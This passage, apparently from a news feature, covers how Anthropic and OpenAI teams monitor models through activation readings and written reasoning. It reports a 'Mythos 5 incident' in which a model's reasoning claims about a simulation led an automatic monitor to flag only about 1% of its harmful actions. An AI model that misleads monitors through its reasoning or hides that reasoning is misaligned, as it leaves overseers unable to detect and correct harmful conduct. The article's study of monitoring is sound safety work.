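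Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Another reason is that investigating an incident often depends on knowing what the model was thinking when it acted. The team also worries that written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

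Even extensive written reasoning can mislead. An automatic monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because claims about a simulation in the model's reasoning led it to treat the actions as harmless. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

The most serious objection to the change is that practical tools are easiest to trust when someone already knows the answer, and in an incident nobody does. Anthropic's readings of activations were least conclusive on the most important question, whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. A monitor built on such readings might track a pattern that merely accompanies bad behaviour in today's models and is absent in the next one. Researchers who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of noticing this. This is partly why Gao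 and colleagues still pursue full understanding in small, sparse models.

The two teams can reply that no full account of a model like Mythos 5 is available and that people need to decide now whether such models are safe to use. Reruns and direct questions, which require no theory of the network, were enough to overturn Anthropic's first explanation within two months. Lindsey's team still does some basic research, and does not consider its new monitoring tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
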